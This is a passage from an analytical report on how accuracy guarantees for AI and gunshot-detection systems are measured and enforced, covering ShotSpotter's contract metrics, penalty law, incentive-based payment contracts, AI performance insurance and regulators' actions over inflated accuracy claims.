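| Alerts confirmed as shootings | 122 | 122 |
| Known shootings with no alert | 13 | 104 |
| Share of alerts confirmed | 13% | 13% |
| Share of known shootings detected | 90% | 54% |
| Contract's performance rate | 99% | 90% |

In the second column, the system misses nearly half of the known shootings and still meets the target. This is possible because each false alert adds to both the numerator and the denominator of the accuracy rate. In February 2022, when Manhattan had 105 alerts and 30 missed or dismissed shootings, 165 more alerts of any kind would have raised the rate from 78% to 90%.

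The company's own reviewers decide which sounds become alerts. Sending an alert for a doubtful bang raises the performance rate even if the sound was a car backfiring, while dismissing it risks a recorded miss. The contract does not penalize false alerts. This does not show that reviewers inflate the count, and a company that wanted to save lives would also want them to send doubtful cases.

### Unconfirmed alerts and unreported misses

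The audit's 13% is not true precision either, because an alert without evidence may be a false alarm or a real shot that nobody could prove. Someone can fire into the air, pick up the casings and leave before the police arrive. The tracking report doesn't separate false alarms from unproven shots, so precision in June 2023 could have been anywhere from 13%, if all 771 unconfirmed alerts were false, to 95%, if all were real.

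The NYPD objected to the 13% partly because, it told the auditors, the report records only what officers find in the first investigation, and later evidence may confirm a shooting. That is plausible, but the department doesn't record later confirmations, so nobody can check how many there are. Even the category of unfounded alerts is uncertain. Parascandola (2026) writes in *NYPD to begin releasing data on ‘shots fired’ incidents* that police mark a call as unfounded when they have no video, ballistic evidence or reliable witness, which is a much weaker finding than establishing that the sound was firecrackers.

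A shooting that the system misses enters the formula only if the police learn of it from a 911 call or a patrol and tell SoundThinking, so an unreported miss leaves the performance rate unchanged. Shootings with victims are usually reported. In Chicago, police gave aid to 498 gunshot victims after ShotSpotter alerts between December 2020 and May 2024, and only 30 of those cases had no matching 911 call. Shots that hit nobody are less likely to be reported. Of the 122 confirmed alerts in New York's June 2023 data, 33 had no 911 call, and the share is probably higher for gunfire in general, because a 911 call is one of the ways to confirm an alert.

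SoundThinking's main sales argument makes the problem look larger. In announcing its latest New York renewal, SoundThinking (2025) wrote that more than 80% of gunfire can go unreported to 911, and that its average monthly accuracy in the city in 2024 was 94%. If both figures are right and police hear of only one missed shooting in five, then for every 94 alerts there would be six known misses and 24 unknown ones. The rate would be 94 ÷ 124, or about 76%, even if every alert were real. This calculation is rough because patrols report some misses too, but the more gunfire goes unreported, the stronger the case for buying a detector and the less complete the count of its misses.

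### What the Chicago records showed

Chicago's contract had the same 90% standard. The news organisation Type Investigations and the newspaper *South Side Weekly* tested it by starting from recorded gun crimes instead of alerts. They took the city's public data on homicides, nonfatal shootings and reckless firearm discharges from January 2023 to August 2024, excluded those indoors or in a vehicle, and looked for a ShotSpotter alert within half a mile and one hour of each remaining incident.

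On average, 78% of the incidents had an alert. The monthly share never reached 90%, ranging from about 70% in July 2023 to nearly 86% in February 2023. For homicides and nonfatal shootings alone, the average was 70%. The incidents without an alert included at least 180 gun homicides. A separate police spreadsheet listed no alert for 41% of the fatal and nonfatal shootings in the coverage area, though it may have included indoor shootings, which the contract excludes.

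The reporters' matching favoured the company. The contract requires a location within 25 metres in under 60 seconds, but the reporters accepted alerts up to half a mile away and an hour later, which could easily belong to different shots. However, the public data don't show which guns had silencers or fired small rounds, so some of the misses may fall outside the contract's terms. About six in ten would have to do so for the true rate to reach 90%. The reporters thought this unlikely, because criminals rarely use silencers and police rarely trace guns below .25 calibre to crimes.

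SoundThinking didn't explain the summer decline. Possible causes include street noise, which the company blamed for misses in Manhattan, and more shootings in a short time. An accuracy standard based on a yearly average could hide a poor July, when shootings typically peak, while New York's quarterly rule might reveal it.

### SoundThinking's defence

The Chicago police and SoundThinking have repeatedly said that the sensors detect more than 97% of gunfire. Type Investigations reports no calculation behind that number, but New York's formula would produce a similar one even from the reporters' own count of misses. They found roughly 1,200 incidents without an alert, and ShotSpotter sent more than 70,000 alerts over the same 20 months:

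70,000 ÷ (70,000 + 1,200) = 98.3%.

The 78% and "more than 97%" figures can therefore both describe the same misses. SoundThinking told the reporters that it relies on police feedback about missed and misplaced shots, and on monthly scoreboards it produces for each police district. That is close to New York's method, which suggests, but does not prove, that the 97% was also calculated by counting every alert as a real shot.

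In a fuller reply sent later through a lawyer, the company said that the reporters had used selective data that didn't reflect the contract's criteria, and that the Chicago police had never found a breach although the city had a financial incentive to look for one. The lack of a breach finding is weak evidence that the system was accurate. Police emailed the company at least 575 times in 2023 about missed or misplaced shots, but with tens of thousands of alerts a year, 575 misses would barely change a rate calculated in New York's way. In an internal email, a SoundThinking executive admitted that the system had missed a 55-round shooting that wounded two men, because nearby sensors weren't working properly.

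After Chicago's Inspector General found in 2021 that police recovered evidence of a gun crime after fewer than 10% of alerts, SoundThinking argued that an alert is itself "digital" evidence of a gun crime. The company is right that missing casings don't prove a false alarm. But if an alert counts as proof that it was correct, no observation could show an error, and there would be no independent label for testing the guarantee.

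The NYPD defends the system mainly on speed. In June 2023 officers reached the scene of an alert in 3 minutes 50 seconds on average, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds for a 911 call about outdoor shots. The department says the real gain is larger because callers may hesitate before dialing. A police force could reasonably accept many false alarms in exchange for faster help, but it would then want a service level for response time or victims found, because the 90% figure measures neither.

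Chicago switched the alerts off in September 2024, after Mayor Brandon Johnson declined to renew the contract. Hours before the shutoff, his office said the city was looking for technology that could detect incidents with 95% accuracy. That figure is higher, but without a formula it could mean any of the rates above. The city has since changed its plan for testing such technology, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (Lum, 2026) reports that on 18 November the council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay.

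### The New York renewal

New York kept the system after a 2024 audit by the Comptroller recommended that the NYPD evaluate it more thoroughly before renewing the contract. The department refused, saying that a lapse could endanger the public. In February 2025 the Comptroller declined to register the renewal on procedural grounds. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) explains that the city's rules allowed a three-year renewal, to December 2027, but the new agreement added an option for a fourth year at a higher fee. The NYPD had also signed it without the legal approvals required when terms change. The audit played no part in the decision, because the Comptroller can check only whether an agency followed procedure.

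Brad Lander, then New York City Comptroller, said that the contract gave SoundThinking no incentive to reduce false alarms. The company replied that the NYPD had asked for the extra year, that the problem was a technicality, and that the contract contained service levels with financial penalties. Lander's criticism and the company's claim about penalties can both be true, because the penalties apply to missed gunfire, not to false alarms.

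Thirteen days after the refusal, SoundThinking announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. According to its August 2026 quarterly filing, the company booked about $3.5 million of catch-up revenue in early 2025 from two three-year renewals with the NYPD. The contract runs to the end of 2027, according to *Legislation on Towing, Ghost Plates, School Safety and NYPD Hiring*, Hearing Hearings' summary of a June 2026 council hearing.

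At that hearing the NYPD acknowledged that it had no systematic data on confirmed gunfire incidents, although individual complaint reports have a checkbox for them. By then the department had been applying a 90% standard to these incidents for four years. The council was considering a bill that would require reports on gunfire. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 935* (2026), the original version required weekly reports with a description of each shooting. The NYPD wanted quarterly reports without the descriptions, and a year to prepare. Parascandola reports that the law the council passed in August requires the department to publish the date, time and location of gunfire incidents every quarter from 2027, including those in which nobody is hit.

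Outsiders could then repeat the Chicago analysis in New York, because the city's public records of police calls already include ShotSpotter alerts. The new data will still omit shots that nobody reported. The data will arrive just as the city has to decide whether to renew the contract again, and on what terms. In 2024, the NYPD told the auditors that it was open to a better standard but that they hadn't proposed one.

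A better standard could count only confirmed alerts as detections and set a separate limit on unconfirmed alerts per square mile. Both figures would then depend on how thoroughly the police searched, so the parties would need to agree on a search procedure for a random sample of alerts. Test shots would avoid the labelling problem, because officers who fire a gun at a secret time and place know what the system should report. With 60 test shots a year and a rule that 11 or more misses is a breach, a system with a true detection rate of 90% would be in breach in about 3% of years. A system that detected 78%, the average in the Chicago records, would be in breach in about 80% of years.

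## Penalties, payment schemes and insurance

When SoundThinking missed its target in Manhattan, New York's police recovered about 8% of the annual cost of coverage there. Whether a remedy of that size makes a vendor improve depends on how much the vendor saves by letting quality decline and how likely the buyer is to detect the decline.

### What each remedy makes a vendor do

Suppose the claims vendor charges £3 a claim, or £60,000 a month, and keeps £15,000 as profit. It spends £20,000 a month on upkeep, which means checking recent complex claims and retraining the model on them. Without upkeep, accuracy on complex claims would fall from 80% to 62%, and overall accuracy at the signing mix would fall from 95.3% to 92.6%. The model would then make 1,480 errors a month instead of 940. If an error costs the insurer £100 on average, skipping upkeep saves the vendor £20,000 a month and costs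 the insurer £54,000.

The table shows what the vendor would lose under five remedies if the insurer always detected the miss.

| Remedy | Vendor's loss |
|---|---|
| Credit of 10% of the month's fee | £6,000 |
| Credit of 50% of the month's fee | £30,000 |
| Refund of the month's fee | £60,000 |
| £100 for each error above the permitted 1,000 | £48,000 |
| Termination with 24 months left | £360,000 of future profit |

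With the 10% credit, the vendor is better off missing the target every month and paying the credit than meeting the target. A credit also can't exceed the fee, so it gives a buyer little protection when errors cost far more than the service.

A refund is large enough to matter here, but once the vendor has missed the monthly target, further errors don't increase it. A vendor that knows by the 20th that it has missed the target has no further reason to fix anything before the 31st. Agreed damages for each error preserve the incentive, because the 1,480th error costs the vendor as much as the 1,001st. Riskified's chargeback guarantee preserves it in the same way.

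Compensation doesn't restore the model's accuracy, so the insurer may also want to require the vendor to restore it within, say, 60 days. This duty is weak unless the contract requires a retest on fresh claims and sets a consequence for failing it, because the vendor could otherwise make one attempt and report that it tried. Courts also rarely order a company to carry out technical work over a long period, and usually award damages instead.

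The insurer's right to end the contract puts the most money at stake, but the insurer would need another system before using it. If replacing the vendor takes six months, the vendor may doubt that the insurer will leave. An insurer that owns a large set of labelled claims can make the threat more believable, because a rival vendor could start training and testing on them immediately.

### When courts refuse an agreed sum

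Parties often fix the damages in advance because the loss is hard to prove. Courts in the US and England enforce such clauses within limits. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, allows an agreed sum that is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. Courts treat an unreasonably large sum as a penalty and won't enforce it.

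The UK Supreme Court restated the English rule on penalties in 2015, in *Cavendish v Makdessi* and *ParkingEye v Beavis*. A sum payable on breach is a penalty if it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in performance, which can go beyond compensation. The court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park because the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available, even though it lost nothing directly from the overstay.

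The insurer's £100 per error would probably be enforceable under either rule if the insurer kept a record of how it calculated the figure, for example from average overpayments and the cost of an adjuster's time. A flat charge of £1 million for any month in which the vendor missed the target would be much harder to defend if the vendor earned only £60,000 a month.

The English rule against penalties covers only sums due on a breach of contract. If the parties agree a lower basic fee plus a bonus for each month the system meets the target, a vendor that misses the target has not broken the contract, and the rule generally doesn't apply. Courts look at the substance of a clause, so relabelling a penalty doesn't avoid the rule.

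"Sole remedy" wording causes the opposite problem, a payment that is too small. If the 10% credit is the insurer's sole remedy, the insurer collects £6,000 for a month in which the extra errors cost it £54,000, and it can't sue for the rest. Depending on the drafting, it may also lose the right to terminate for repeated misses. For sales of goods in the US, the Uniform Commercial Code restores the ordinary remedies when an exclusive remedy "fails of its essential purpose", for example when a seller never manages the promised repair. It is less certain how far this protects buyers of online services. English courts can strike down an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, and they expect clear words before they find that a party gave up its ordinary right to damages. A buyer can avoid the dispute by having the contract state that credits are price adjustments and don't affect its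 other rights.

### Paying for effort the buyer cannot see

The insurer can't see whether the vendor does its upkeep. It sees only results, and those depend partly on luck. Economists call this moral hazard. Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Delegated Classification*, worked out how a buyer should pay for a trained model in that position. Their model has four steps:

1. The buyer announces a payment for every possible test score.
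2. The vendor privately decides how many labelled examples to buy for training. More examples cost more and usually give a better model.
3. The vendor trains the model and delivers it.
4. The buyer tests the model on fresh labelled cases and pays according to the score.

A vendor paid the same for every score buys as few examples as possible. A payment that rises steadily with accuracy gives some incentive to buy more, but in the paper's main example, an all-or-nothing payment above a threshold produced a more accurate model for the same budget.

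Their first theorem covers a vendor with two options, high effort and low effort. The buyer wants high effort and wants to keep its largest possible payment as small as it can. The best contract pays one fixed sum for every score that is more likely after high effort than after low effort, and nothing for the others. The sum is

payment = extra cost of high effort ÷ distance between the two sets of scores.

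The distance is the total variation distance, which is 0 if high and low effort produce the same distribution of scores and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. The harder it is to tell them apart, the larger the payment the buyer has to promise. The payment rule is also a statistical test that minimises the sum of the probabilities of two errors: paying a vendor for low effort and refusing to pay one for high effort.

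With more than two levels of effort, a threshold is still the best rule if scores rise with effort and extra effort brings diminishing returns. Without such conditions, finding the best all-or-nothing contract can be computationally intractable. In experiments on real learning curves, thresholds were optimal in more than 85% of cases, and restricting the contract to simple forms generally raised the budget by less than 1%.

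### A bonus for the claims vendor

The theorem can be used to set a bonus for the claims vendor. High effort means doing the upkeep, which costs £20,000 and gives 95.3% accuracy, while low effort gives 92.6%. The insurer labels a random sample each month and pays the bonus if the errors stay within a limit.

| Claims labelled | Most errors allowed | Bonus earned with upkeep | Bonus earned without | Smallest bonus that works |
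|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 67% of months | 24% | £46,800 |
| 400 | 23 | 87% | 12% | £26,800 |
| 1,600 | 95 | 99% | 1% | £20,500 |

With 400 labels, upkeep raises the chance of a bonus by 74.6 percentage points, so a bonus of about £26,800 (£20,000 ÷ 0.746) would offset the £20,000 a month that a vendor saves by skipping upkeep. The insurer could offer this without spending more overall by cutting the basic fee to £36,800. A diligent vendor would still receive £60,000 a month on average, while one that skipped upkeep would receive about £40,000, which cancels its saving. The bonus should be a little higher than this so that upkeep is clearly the better choice.

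This limit of 23 errors is stricter than the limit of 27 that kept false findings of breach below 5%. A diligent vendor misses the bonus in about one month in seven. That rate would be unfair for findings of breach, but it is acceptable for a bonus if the basic fee allows for it.

Larger samples reduce the bonus but cost money. At half an hour a claim and £25 an hour, going from 400 labels to 1,600 costs £15,000 a month and saves the insurer about £2,900 in expected bonuses. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, study this trade-off using contracts in which the buyer runs a cheap check first and pays for a detailed one only when the first result makes it worthwhile. They show that the cost of inspection can cancel the whole benefit. In one example, good work is worth 2 to the buyer and costs the vendor 1, but the buyer can recognise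 it only by spending 1, so the buyer gains nothing.

The larger the payment for a good result, the less often the buyer has to inspect, so in theory an enormous payment could bring the expected cost of inspection close to zero. Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic and rule it out, for example by requiring that an inspection can only lower the payment. The penalty rules similarly limit charges for bad results, since a court is unlikely to enforce a ruinous charge for the one bad month that an insurer happens to audit.

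### How drift breaks the payment rule

The 2023 model assumes that the buyer's test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and that the buyer knows, or can estimate, how accuracy rises with effort. Both assumptions fail when the fleets arrive and complex claims reach 30%. A vendor that does its upkeep is now 92.6% accurate and earns the bonus in only 12% of months, while one that skips it is 87.2% accurate and almost never earns the bonus. Upkeep therefore brings in about £3,200 in expected bonuses but costs £20,000, so a profit-seeking vendor stops doing it just when the insurer most needs it.

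An easier mix of claims similarly weakens the vendor's incentive for upkeep. If complex claims fell to 5% of the total, the vendor would earn the bonus in 99.9% of months with upkeep and 98% without, so upkeep would be worth about £500 to the vendor.

Saig and colleagues found the first of these effects without any drift, in experiments where the buyer estimated the learning curve from a small pilot dataset. The delivered model was only somewhat worse when the buyer expected too little accuracy, but accuracy collapsed when the buyer expected even slightly too much, because the vendor judged the target out of reach and trained on the smallest dataset it could. Drift towards harder cases puts a sensible target out of reach in the same way.

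The insurer can fix the bonus rule by testing only complex claims, where the vendor's effort affects accuracy. Suppose it labels 200 complex claims a month and pays the bonus if the model gets at most 56 wrong. A model with 80% accuracy would almost always pass and one with 62% would almost always fail, so a bonus of about £20,100 is enough. This test needs half as many labels as the original and works for any mix of simple and complex claims. The vendor would then have little reason to maintain accuracy on simple claims, so the contract should keep a separate minimum for those. A new claims rule that reverses some correct answers would still invalidate the calculation until the vendor had retrained the model.

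### A cheaper model behind the same name

A vendor that sells generated text can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) point out in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* that payment per token rewards this, because the buyer pays the same rate whichever model wrote the text. In their scheme, software scores each response and the payment depends on the score.

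The buyer usually doesn't know what each model costs to run, so they assume that it knows only an upper limit on the difference. They prove that the best contract is again a statistical test multiplied by a sum of money. If the buyer wants the smallest maximum payment, the sum is

cost limit ÷ (1 − R),

where R adds the chance of paying for the cheap model's work to the chance of refusing the good model's. If the buyer wants the lowest average bill, it should use a test that minimises the ratio of wrong payments to right ones. That contract pays only for the highest scores, so a cautious vendor might refuse it.

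If the only results are pass and fail, the payment for a pass has to be at least

difference in cost ÷ difference in pass rates.

The buyer therefore pays more when the two models are close in quality. The team calculated payments for three sizes of an open coding model on two sets of programming problems. The contract for the easier set cost more because the models' pass rates were closer on it. Not knowing the vendor's costs added about 15% to the payment. On chat questions scored from 1 to 10, the contract with the smallest maximum payment paid nothing for the worst answers, a base rate for most, and extra for the best.

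These results depend on knowing how often each model earns each score, and Saig and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark questions don't reflect what real users ask. If users' questions get harder, an honest vendor's scores and pay both fall.

### Buyers who can leave at any time

Customers can often cancel AI services whenever they like. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) show that this can make a good payment rule fail. Suppose the vendor gets a large sum only if every task succeeds. If the customer leaves after the first failure, the vendor never gets paid, whichever model it uses, so it uses the cheap one. Paying for each success can fail when the customer leaves after the first success, because the vendor is paid only once and a cheap model may reach that success at a lower total cost. In their example of two older Anthropic models on a coding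 test, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much to run.

Their solution pays a fixed sum if, when the customer leaves, the results so far are at least as likely to have come from the promised model as from the cheap one. The sum must be large enough to work even if the customer leaves at the worst moment. When nobody knows how often each model succeeds, they replace the comparison with a running score like the one in the claims contract's breach rule. With that contract's cutoff of 80, a vendor that keeps its promised quality has at most a 1.25% chance of losing its payment, however the customer decides when to leave. The vendor would lose that protection once the fleets pushed accuracy below the promise.

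A payment that deters one kind of cheating may not deter others. In simulations, a contract designed to deter the use of one cheap model failed to deter the use of some alternatives, though on test results for Anthropic's models it deterred the use of every other model in the comparison. The team also assumes that the customer can dictate terms, which many can't. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) suggests that if a few companies dominate the market, only buyers with enough power to set their own payment terms will get payment by results. However, several large providers already promote it.

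Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) explain in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* that optimal contracts can be opaque and brittle. They also discuss simpler contracts that pay a fixed share of the value produced, which hold up better when the buyer is unsure of the facts. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) tested this kind of contract in a simulation with two small language models. After 3,000 rounds, the buyer had learned a share close to the theoretical best.

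### Insuring an accuracy guarantee

A small vendor may be unable to pay a large remedy. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has offered insurance against AI underperformance under the name aiSure. In one version, the vendor guarantees its model's performance to customers, and Munich Re covers what the vendor owes if the model falls short. In another, a company insures its own losses from a model it uses. For example, Munich Re says a bank that replaces human property valuers with a model can insure against mistakes that a human valuer would not have made.

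In February 2026 the insurer Mosaic began to sell cover built on aiSure, with an initial limit of 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Mosaic does the underwriting and Munich Re supplies technical expertise (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). The insurers settle claims based on measured performance, which should avoid a long investigation. Outages, data breaches and negligent use are left to the customer's other policies.

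The policy sets the trigger at the accuracy threshold the vendor has promised its customer. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, gave examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A vendor might promise that a property model's valuations will be within 10% of the sale price, that a quality-control system will find 95% of defects, or that a fraud detector will catch 98% of fraudulent transactions. The last two are promises of recall, so the insurer needs to know how many defects or frauds the system missed, which raises the problems of missing labels.

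Munich Re's *aiSure* page names several insured guarantees:

- MKIII sells a model that helps credit unions decide on loans. The cover includes losses from data drift and from shifts in borrowers' behaviour.
- Barker values luxury goods that borrowers pledge as security. It pays the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re covers Barker's warranty.
- BforeAI predicts which internet domains attackers will use.
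- FUGU screens online orders for fraud.

The trade publication Carrier Management describes another, from the German company TWAICE, which estimates the health of electric-vehicle batteries. According to Munich Re's Michael Berger, if an estimate is off by more than 2%, customers receive eight times what they paid, which the publication takes to mean the price of the battery.

Under the MKIII cover, an insurer accepts the risk of both covariate shift and concept drift for a fee. Most vendors offer less, and Gartner advises sellers to state that drift is not a breach.

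### How drift enters the premium

Underwriters work from past predictions and their true outcomes. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the insurer first examines how the vendor builds, monitors and updates the model, looking for risks such as unrepresentative training data and drift. It then estimates from past performance how likely the model is to miss its threshold. Better and more stable models get lower premiums. In *Insuring AI*, a talk to actuaries, Munich Re underwriter Prosiegel said the data review covers variation over time, variation between subsets of cases, stress tests and the outlook for the business.

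For the claims vendor, suppose a missed month costs £30,000 and the model missed the target in two of the last 36 months. The expected cost is about £20,000 a year. But two misses in 36 months are reasonably consistent with a true miss rate of 16.5% a month, which would cost about £59,000 a year. The insurer has to charge for that uncertainty, and a vendor with only six months of records might not get cover at all.

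The history also describes different conditions from those the insurer is covering. If no fleet claims appear in the 36 months, the records can't show how the model handles them. Every retraining also replaces the model that produced the records. The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* (2024) notes that updates to foundation models, the large general models that others build on, make underwriting harder and require closer monitoring. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that because AI agents change quickly, a single assessment at the start of a policy is unlikely to stay accurate until renewal.

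The same American Bar Association article argues that drift meets the usual conditions for insurance, since it can cause a loss but no gain, the parties can measure it, and it happens by chance. Its example is a fraud model whose error rate doubles from 10% to 20% when the data change. The argument is sound for padded repair bills, which neither party caused, but weaker for the fleets, because the insurance company chose to cover them and knew when they would arrive. A careful policy would require notice of such changes or exclude them.

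Insurance can also weaken the incentive for upkeep. If an insurer reimbursed 90% of every lost bonus, upkeep worth £20,000 to the claims vendor would be worth only £2,000. A large deductible, or a premium that rises after each miss, would restore some of that incentive. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) makes the related point that accurate premiums only move losses from one party to another, and that the worst losses shrink only if the insurer's warning signs also trigger controls before the damage occurs.

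### Failures that arrive together

Insurers rely on losses being mostly independent. With 100 insured vendors, each with a 5% chance of a claim in a year, an insurer expects five claims and has only about a 1% chance of more than ten. If all 100 built on one foundation model, and the only source of claims was a 5% yearly chance of a faulty update that hurt them all, the insurer would still expect five claims a year on average. But it would pay no claims in 19 years out of 20 and 100 claims in the other.

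In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider this the only new problem in insuring AI. They compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. The market is dividing by type of risk. Munich Re is the insurer most associated with performance and drift, while some general insurers are adding exclusions for AI. The comparison is based on what insurers publicly say they cover, so it gives an upper limit on what the policies would pay.

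There is much less evidence on actual payouts. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that the product already has claims experience, but gave no numbers. Munich Re's case studies describe the guarantees and their benefits to vendors, and the company has an interest in presenting them well. Buyers should be wary of its suggestion that a guarantee can replace a long trial of the system, which is also a sales argument. A payout compensates for losses that the policy defines, but a trial on the buyer's own cases might have prevented them. Allianz Commercial, another insurer, says that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because losses are hidden in cyber, directors' and liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*).

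### When a public authority steps in

A buyer without a contractual remedy may still benefit if a regulator challenges the vendor's claims as deceptive. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general's office found that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figures it advertises, or to have an independent auditor support them.

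Even if it had found no severe errors, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries carefully to show with 95% confidence that its severe error rate was below one in 100,000.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a similar case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the company had developed the tool's model only for academic writing, and independent testing on general text found an accuracy of 53%, little better than chance. The order, which became final in August 2025, bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to notify customers, but it doesn't require refunds. The case resembles the dispute over covered inputs, though brought by a regulator, because the advertised figure didn't say which kind of text it applied to.

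Evolv, which sells AI-based weapons scanners, settled with the FTC in November 2024 over claims about what its scanners could detect. The settlement gave certain schools the option to cancel their contracts, many of which ran for several years.
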